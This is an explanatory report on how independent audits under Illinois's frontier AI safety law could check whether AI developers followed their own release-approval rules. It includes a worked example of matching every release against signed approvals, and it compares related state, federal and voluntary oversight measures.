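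The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. From then on, the company must "annually retain" an auditor. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

The law also doesn't specify what period an audit must cover. The auditor should cover every release since the last audit, because an opinion about a single date, like the accountants' opinion on internal control, would not be enough.

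### What the auditor examines

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Because the developer must comply with its own framework, the auditor has to compare the developer's conduct with the commitments in that framework.

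The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including its internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The Act lets the company set its own danger thresholds, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass the audit by following them.

Auditors must work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial accounts, but there are no established equivalents for AI safety frameworks. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He has an interest in limiting such laws, but he is right, because two competent firms could currently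 audit the same company in very different ways.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of these models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. That seems sensible for auditing release approvals, because most of the work is matching records, and specialists are needed mainly to judge whether the approver received accurate test results.

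The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it published under the Act. However, it may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for information that could help someone steal a model, but they would be a serious obstacle if they stopped the auditor from matching thousands of log entries with approvals. The auditor should therefore agree with the developer beforehand on how to run that comparison on the developer's computers. The Act also does not explicitly entitle the auditor to records held by a business partner, so the auditor could miss a release by a partner, such as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

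The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the people who took part and any conflicts of interest
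- the lead auditor's signature

The description of methods could be especially useful to outsiders because it should show whether the auditor started from a list of releases or only read the approvals on file.

### When an unapproved release is a deviation

The Act doesn't require a single approver. A developer could let a committee or a product manager decide, as long as its framework describes how somebody reviews the risks. But if the framework names an approver, the developer must comply with that too, so an unapproved release violates both the Act and company policy.

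Suppose that a company releases a model and its chief executive did not approve it beforehand:

| Company's rule | What happened | Deviation from Section 10? |
|---|---|---|
| The framework requires the chief executive's prior approval | Nobody asked her | Yes |
| The framework requires the chief executive's prior approval | She signed the day after release | Yes, though the auditor might not consider it material |
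| The framework requires a risk review but names no approver | Staff did the review | No |
| Only an internal manual requires her approval | Nobody asked her | Probably not, but it is relevant to internal controls |

The last row gives companies a reason to keep their approval rules out of the framework. Some also have more than one document to choose from. OpenAI's rule on who decides is in its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which Mondaq describes as designed to align with the three states' laws. An auditor would have to find out which document the company treats as its framework under the Act, and whether that document incorporates the approval rule.

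False information is harder to classify. If staff left a failed test out of the report that the chief executive approved, she still gave her approval, but the staff may have broken the framework's testing rules. The Act also prohibits a large developer from making materially false statements about its compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it could apply to what the company told its auditor.

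In assessing "designation and empowerment", the auditor could examine whether an officer who signs off on releases has real power to refuse them, which a signature does not show. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for instance, is an employee and shares decisions with the chief executive. The auditor could look for releases that such an officer delayed or refused, and check whether the company respected those decisions. Finding none would not prove that the officer is powerless, since there may have been no release that warranted refusal.

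The definition of "deploy" is also open to interpretation. It covers making a model available to a third party for use, but not when the primary purpose is research, development or evaluation. A company that gave 100,000 customers access to a new model could call the release a trial. The auditor should check what the customers were told and whether anyone was collecting and analysing the results.

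A developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. So a company could stop requiring the chief executive's approval on 1 March, release a model without it on 2 March and publish the new rule on 30 March. An auditor who had only the public versions would wrongly record a deviation. Auditors therefore need the internal version with a reliable date, partly to check that the company didn't write the change after the release.

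### What "substantially complied" could hide

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially complied" or "material deviations". If a company made 20 releases in a year and one went ahead without approval, an auditor might reasonably call that substantial compliance, because 95% of the releases followed the rule. If the auditor also judged the exception immaterial because the model turned out to be harmless, the report could leave it out.

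The qualification is reasonable, because the framework may contain hundreds of commitments, and a report that gave a document filed a day late as much prominence as an unapproved release would be hard to use. But the auditor can list minor deviations in an appendix, since the Act sets only the minimum contents of the report. For release approvals, the auditor should list every failure, because there are few releases and readers can't judge the seriousness of a failure that the report leaves out.

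The state attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", even if the auditor found substantial compliance overall. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the money alone is unlikely to deter anyone. Bad publicity may deter developers more, if the public can read the findings.

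The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as these concerns permit.

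The developer, not the auditor, makes the redactions. A company would struggle to argue that a missing signature is a trade secret, but it might redact the name of an unannounced model used internally, along with the date. Readers would then learn that an approval was missing but not what it was for.

Even state officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a copy with permitted redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected them to obtain some, but the Act doesn't explain how. The company must keep the full report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, which preserves it for a later investigation.

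### Would an auditor chosen by the developer tell the truth?

The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. However, the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The Act therefore meets the definition of independence used for the other cases with respect to pay, but not reappointment.

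The best evidence on how much this matters comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new system, while the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

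In the new system, each plant received a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent teams also repeated some of the auditors' measurements, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their reports were.

Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants.

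The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them, because the plants were selected at random and the two groups are unlikely to have differed much beforehand. It shows less clearly which change mattered most, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks were introduced together. If Illinois adopted only one of them, it could get much less than the full benefit.

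A large firm that audits AI developers may have more to lose from a scandal than the auditors of factories in Gujarat did, and in Illinois the lead auditor must sign a report that the public can read in part. But anyone with the right equipment can measure a factory's emissions again, while a missing approval may be visible only in records that the developer controls. An auditor who wanted to be lenient might not need to lie, because he could accept the company's list of releases without testing whether it was complete.

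Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder for AI. Few firms have the expertise, and some may work for a competitor. Developers would also have good reason to worry about sharing secrets with a firm they didn't choose. The state could address much of this by approving a pool of auditors and letting developers object to any with a conflict of interest.

Central payment looks easier because the Act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it, and the legislature could amend it to fund the audits the same way. Back-checks would be even cheaper, because a second auditor could recheck every release approval at a company that makes only a few releases a year. Neither change would require the state to decide which models are safe.

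Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said his colleagues were debating whether to require audits at all, and how to keep auditors honest if the companies they audit choose and pay them, Keith reported. The lawmakers also wanted to avoid expanding government, which makes having the state assign auditors less attractive to them.

### Other laws and promises

California and New York passed laws on the same kinds of developers before Illinois did. The law firm Cooley concludes that neither law requires an independent audit of compliance, but NPR Illinois reports that New York requires one audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify. Cooley is probably right, because it refers specifically to New York's amended law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes Illinois as the first state to mandate these audits. In California and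 New York, outsiders therefore depend mainly on the developer's disclosures, incident reports and state enforcement.

The European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) generally asks signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. It allows exceptions, for instance if a signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. They could find that an approver had relied on a weak test, but they have no particular reason to check whether the right person approved the release.

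In September 2026 six American technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so no court can order a company to let the auditor in.

Earlier that month Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Because they could see an approval as it happened, they could notice a backdated signature more easily than an annual auditor could. But this would only help if the company let them see release decisions as well as models, and they too might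 need the company's goodwill to stay.

### What Congress might change

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require annual compliance audits. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would cover developers that have revenue above $50 million and spend at least $1 billion on AI-related development over three years. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, far more than in Illinois.

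The very largest developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would continuously assess whether the company's safeguards were good enough, so its work would be closer to an adequacy review. It could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Licensing would let the government exclude bad verifiers, but each developer would still hire its own. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

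As introduced in July, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers, and the summary named SB 315 among the laws it targeted. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would leave in place state laws that are more protective, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, and that the new version adds audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

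The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order is not a statute, and opponents argue that the president has no power to eliminate state laws. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026. Keith reported that two speakers at a conference that month did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year.

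The Illinois Act would let a developer comply with designated future federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits. Morrison Foerster points out that California and New York set no such condition. The federal audits must cover the developer's risk assessments and its reporting of safety incidents, but they need not cover whether it followed its own framework. Illinois could therefore accept a federal audit in which nobody checks who approved a release.

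## How an audit of AI release approvals could be carried out

Illinois will require auditors to check whether developers followed their own frameworks, but no established method for this exists. California may produce one. In September 2026, its governor signed a law on standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), he also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

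Researchers and companies have published several proposals for outside checks. Most are mainly about whether a model is safe, and only some would show whether the right person approved its release.

### What the published proposals cover

The most practical guide to compliance reviews is the 2025 paper by Homewood and colleagues. It covers who does the review, what evidence they see, how they assess it, what the company discloses, how the company responds to a breach and when reviews take place. Homewood and colleagues favour the Big Four accounting firms as reviewers because they have experience with compliance work and confidential information. These firms know little about advanced AI, so a more ambitious company would add a specialist evaluation firm as a subcontractor. It would also commission a review every year, rather than only when convenient.

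The paper's list of possible evidence includes most of what an audit of approvals needs, such as approval emails, request tickets, board minutes and system logs. But in the minimalist version, the reviewer sees only high-level material, such as organisation charts, minutes and public statements. These would show who is supposed to approve a release, but often not whether that person did. Only the most comprehensive version includes system logs, which the paper classes as technical evidence. Without these logs, a reviewer would struggle to find a release that nobody had put forward for approval.

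For companies willing to pay more, Homewood and colleagues suggest translating the framework into specific controls and having the assessor test a random set for each objective. Random testing is sensible for a framework with hundreds of commitments, but it could miss the approval rule. In the paper's mock example, one objective has five controls. If the assessor tested two, any given control would have a 60% chance of being left out. An auditor of approvals should therefore always test the approval control.

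Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, address the approval decision more directly. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit provides:

| Level | Typical length | Evidence about approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews about who decides |
| 2 | Months | Release checklists, decision records, interviews about what happens in practice |
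| 3 | Several years | Auditors review major release decisions as they happen |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams |

In one sample conclusion at the second level, the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". This is close to a finding that an approval followed the rules, but it covers only one deployment. Auditors at that level assume that their sample is representative and that the company isn't deceiving them, so they could miss an unapproved release of a system they never examined.

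Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the first and $1 million or more for the second. An audit of approvals alone should cost less than a full second-level audit, because much of the cost of a full audit comes from testing models.

A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how outsiders can confirm a developer's safety tests, try their own methods or supply missing expertise. It excludes broader AI auditing and assessments of regulatory compliance. An outsider could follow the report fully without learning who approved the release, but its methods are useful for checking what the approver was told.

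Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored what twelve developers had promised in writing. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for defining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and six, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 75%. The promises to check compliance were much weaker, and seven developers scored zero for internal audit. On external audit, the Emirati company G42 scored 90% for promising annual outside audits of compliance, and Anthropic scored 75% for its roughly annual review of procedure. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but no audit of whether it followed its own framework.

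These scores rate published documents, so they don't show whether a company follows its procedure, or whether it has a strict one that it never published. But they suggest that most of these developers have written down a decision process that an auditor could test, while few have promised to let anyone test it.

### Fix the rule and the delegations first

Suppose a developer's framework requires the chief executive to approve every release in writing before access begins. The rule covers releases to the public, to partners and to more than 100 of the company's own staff. An auditor wants to know whether the company followed the rule last year.

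The auditor should first collect every version of the rule that applied during the year, along with every delegation and claimed exemption, and use them to draw up a calendar of who could approve what on each date. The auditor should take the dates from the document system's version history, because anyone can type an earlier date on a cover page. The calendar should be finished before the auditor looks at the releases, so that there is no temptation to read an ambiguous clause in whichever way makes the results tidier.

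Safety frameworks are often too vague to audit easily. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had named three councils in one version of its framework and replaced them in the next with an "appropriate governance function". An auditor couldn't tell from that phrase alone whose approval a release needed, but he could ask for the internal document that identifies the function. If no such document existed before the release, he should report that he could not determine compliance. Homewood and colleagues also suggest this for commitments that are too unclear to assess.

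Still, vagueness is a smaller problem for approvals than for most of a framework. Once the company has identified the approver, it is much easier to establish whether that person signed before the release than whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon.

An approver who can rewrite the rule is a more serious problem, because she can drop a requirement just before a release without breaking the rule. The auditor can list each change with its date, author and the releases it affected. The auditor can also report whether those releases would have met the old rule, as with Anthropic's longer testing interval. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them, because outsiders otherwise can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment.

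Publicity won't stop a chief executive who is willing to put up with it. Applying a looser rule only to models whose testing began after the change would probably do more, because nobody could then loosen the rule to release a model already being tested. Requiring the board's consent would also help if the directors are prepared to refuse. But if the approver also controls the board, auditors can only document what happened.

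### List every release

The auditor next builds a list of releases without using the approval file. He needs at least three sources:

- Serving logs, which record which model answered each request and when. They show when customers first used a model on the developer's computers.
- Partner contracts, together with records of the files and access credentials that the company sent. If a partner runs the model in its own data centre, the developer's serving logs may show nothing.
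- Internal access records, which show how many employees could use a model on each date.

Brundage and colleagues call the main danger "portfolio blindness", in which auditors find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier system elsewhere. Their examples include previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, any of which could exist without a public announcement.

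The auditor should also check the list against records that the release team doesn't control. For example, a cloud provider's bills might show heavy computer use that the listed models don't account for. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a large experiment, but the auditor should ask for it.

Developers have good reason to be nervous about opening these records to outsiders, because a careless auditor could leak an unannounced release or a weakness in the company's security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though that figure covers third parties of all kinds and is weak evidence about auditors in particular.

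An audit of approvals can avoid most of this risk because the auditor only has to see model identifiers, dates, recipients and signatures. He doesn't need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), its training data or its users' conversations. For more sensitive records, Brundage and colleagues recommend working on the company's premises or in closed computing environments, and letting only part of the audit team see them.

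If the company still refuses access without adequate justification, they think auditors should draw adverse inferences. At the least, the auditor should name the missing records in the report and give no opinion on the releases those records would have covered. Otherwise a company could improve its result by withholding its most damaging records.

In the example, the company cooperates. The auditor finds 18 releases: eight to the public, six to partners and four for wide internal use.

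### Match each release to an approval

The chief executive signed all 13 approvals in the approval file. Someone who read only the file would report full compliance.

The auditor instead takes each of the 18 releases and looks for its approval. When he finds one, he compares three details:

1. **Signatory.** Did the person who signed have the authority on that date, according to the calendar?
2. **Time.** Did she sign before the first person covered by the rule got access? The auditor should use the time recorded by the approval system and convert both records to the same time zone. A launch at 1 a.m. in London takes place on the previous day in California, which is enough to make a late signature look early.
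3. **Model version.** Does the approval identify the file that the company released? A product name isn't enough, because several versions may share it. If the company recorded the file's hash, the comparison takes seconds. If it didn't, specialists may be able to compare statistical patterns in the models' outputs, a method that Brundage and colleagues propose for confirming that the audited model is the one in use.

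Five releases have no approval. The chief executive signed another approval 19 hours after a public launch, and an approval for a partner release names an earlier version of the model. That leaves 11 valid approvals:

| Release to | Releases found | Approvals on file | Valid approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Partners | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Wide internal use | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **13** | **11** |

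The compliance rate is therefore 11 out of 18, or 61%. The chief executive signed late in one of the other seven cases, and in five it seems that nobody asked her.

The breakdown by type of release is more useful than the total. Seven of the eight public releases had valid approvals, but only two of the six partner releases did. An auditor who started from the company's announcements would have missed the partner releases and reported 88% compliance, with one late signature. The team that deals with partners may not know that the rule applies to previews, or it may know and find the rule inconvenient, and the records can't settle which.

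Before finalising these results, the auditor should give the company a chance to correct them. The company might find an email in which the chief executive approved one of the five releases the day before it went out. The rule requires written approval but no particular form, so the email would count, and the total would rise to 12. If she only remembered agreeing to the release over lunch, the total would not change. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping the company's responses in the audit record, so that readers can see what it disputed and how the auditor dealt with it.

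### Why the auditor should test all 18

If exactly one of the 18 releases lacked a valid approval, checking a random sample of five to save work would miss it 72% of the time, because the other 13 would go unchecked.

With seven failures, as here, the sample would include at least one about 95% of the time. But the auditor would still not know which of the other 13 releases had failed, and would probably see too few partner releases to notice the pattern.

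Checking a sample of releases instead of all of them would save little effort. Matching a release to its approval might take a few hours once the auditor has the records. Most of the effort goes into building the list of releases, which he must do even if he samples from it.

### What counts as one release

The figure of 61% depends on how the auditor counts. Developers often release a model in stages, first to a few testers, then to partners and finally to the public. Suppose that three of the unapproved partner releases were previews of models that the company later launched to the public with valid approvals. There are at least three ways to count them:

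| Method | Valid approvals | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count each stage as a separate release | 11 of 18 | 61% |
| Count each model once, from the public launch | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| Count each model once, from the first access covered by the rule | 8 of 15 | 53% |

The last figure is the lowest because the chief executive's approval of each public launch came too late for the preview. In this example, the rule determines which method to use because it covers partner releases separately. If a rule doesn't determine the method, the auditor should choose one and write it down before he sees the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering evaluations in advance in this way to prevent auditors from adjusting their criteria to fit early findings. The auditor should also publish the full list so that readers who prefer another method can do their own count.

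An approval for one stage doesn't automatically cover the next. If the chief executive approved a preview for 50 testers, she may have relied on the group being small, so the auditor should look for wording that covers a wider release.

Later modifications are harder to audit, because the company can change a model's filters and tools without changing the approved file. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit certificate specify the model version, the safety configuration and how people get access, with clear criteria for when a change requires a new review. An approval should include the same details, so that the auditor can compare the approved configuration with the one running on later dates.

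If the rule requires fresh approval for significant changes, each one goes on the list of releases. If it doesn't, the company has broken no rule by making them without fresh approval, and the auditor should report the gap as a defect in the rule's design. There may be thousands of changes in a year, so the auditor can sample the routine ones, but he should check every change that removed or weakened a safeguard.

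The invented rule requires approval for internal use before the 101st employee gets access, but real rules may refer only to "large-scale" or "extensive" use. A headcount can also mislead, because five engineers can run thousands of copies of a model. The auditor should therefore look at how much computing power the model used as well as how many people could use it. If the rule gives no number, he can report both figures for each internal model and check how the company interpreted that wording in earlier cases.

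### Check what the approver was told

The 11 valid approvals have the right signature, time and model version, but the chief executive may have based some of them on false or incomplete information. For each one, the auditor needs a saved copy of the report she received, as it stood when she signed. He then compares the report with the underlying test results and with what staff knew at the time.

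The auditor should also check which version of the model the staff tested. If they tested one version in March and the company approved and released another in April, the approval covers the released version but the test evidence does not. There may be a good argument that the difference was too small to matter, and the auditor should look for it in the report the approver read.

The auditor probably needs technical help at this stage. The Frontier Model Forum describes how an outside assessor can repeat a developer's tests, check whether those tests measure the right thing, and trace the reasoning from the results to the decision. It suggests focusing on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It warns that repeating a test requires a nearly identical model and complete documentation, and that a model's answers vary from one run to the next. So a different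 score when the test is repeated doesn't prove that anyone misled the approver.

To check compliance, the auditor has to find out whether the report accurately described the results and concerns that staff already had, which is a narrower question than whether the tests were good. The auditor can often do this without running the model. If a failed test appears in the laboratory's records but not in the report, that is a problem even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

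In the example, all 11 reports pass this check. If one had left out a failed test, the auditor should have reported 11 approvals that were valid on their face, one of which was based on incomplete information. Lowering the total to 10 of 18, or 56%, would mix a dispute over what the report should have contained with facts that anyone can verify from the logs.

### Interview staff without depending on them

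The auditor learns more from interviews held after the matching, because he can then ask the partner team about four specific releases instead of whether it generally follows the rules. He should also show interviewees the list and ask whether anyone outside the company has used a model that isn't on it.

Employees may not answer auditors frankly. Homewood and colleagues point out that they may fear retaliation, worry about breaking confidentiality agreements or want to protect their pay. Staff who know that auditors will read their messages may also move sensitive discussions to channels that keep no record.

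Employees who followed the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals might reasonably decide to say as little as possible to an auditor. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three dismissed employees believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

A company can reduce this fear by telling staff in writing that they may speak to the auditor and what they may share. The auditor should choose the people he interviews and speak to enough of them that managers can't guess who told him what. Anonymous surveys may help too. It also helps if the company promises in the framework itself not to retaliate. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42 90% for their provisions on speaking up, and OpenAI 25%, partly because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but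 didn't commit the company to not retaliating.

None of this guarantees that employees will be candid. But in the example, the auditor found all seven failures before he spoke to anyone. If every employee had then refused to explain them, he could still have reported the failures.

### Report every exception

The report should list all 18 releases and state for each whether the approval was valid and, if not, what was wrong with it. It should also include the company's explanations, any changes to the rule, any records the auditor couldn't see, and how he counted releases. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the work and get the same result.

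The company may object that publishing this would reveal secrets. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in Financial Express, accepts that details of a model's weaknesses can be dangerous, but distinguishes protecting those details from sparing a company embarrassment. It suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold. The public version would still give the evaluator's conclusion, explain any redactions and note any material disagreement.

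Redacting findings about approvals is easier than redacting findings about safety tests. The auditor can call an unannounced model "partner release 4" and give the month instead of the day. Readers would still learn that the model was released without approval, and nobody could use that information to build a weapon. Competitors might infer something about the company's plans from the number and types of releases, but this isn't a concern for releases that are already public.

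The company then has to decide what to do about the failures. Homewood and colleagues discuss delaying certain releases until the company complies in key areas. In the example, it could suspend new partner releases until that team has a working procedure, while continuing public launches. This would be less disruptive than stopping all releases, and it would encourage the partner team to fix the problem quickly. It might also encourage a superficial fix, so the auditor should check the next few partner releases himself.

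### Check irreversible releases beforehand

An audit in December may find that the company released a dangerous model without approval in January. If the company had published the model's weights, people would have had eleven months to copy them, and the company could not recall those copies after the audit.

The prospect of an audit may prevent some breaches. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected one. They also warn that staff may behave well around the time of a scheduled review and relax afterwards. An audit may not deter a chief executive who thinks that being first to release a model is worth billions.

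Under the third assurance level proposed by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would review major decisions as they happened. In January 2026 the researchers thought this level might become feasible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. It also involves continuous monitoring of models and computing, but approvals can be checked before that monitoring is in place. Before a release, an independent checker could confirm that the right person had signed the approval, that it covered this kind of release, and that it named the exact file to be released. This might take less than an hour if the company keeps good records.

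Developers could also automate part of the check by having the system that serves models to customers block any model file whose hash doesn't appear in a signed approval. As with the locks on nuclear weapons, the protection would depend on who could override it, and it wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights to another computer. But it would prevent a release that happened because somebody forgot to get approval, and any override would leave a record for the auditor.

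Companies will probably resist anything that could delay a launch. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, they have a reasonable case for relying on the later audit, since they can withdraw the model if something is wrong. They can't undo harm already done, however. The case is much weaker for published weights, because a mistake is permanent and an hour's delay does little harm. The approver would still decide whether the model was safe enough to release, and the checker would only confirm that she had made that decision.
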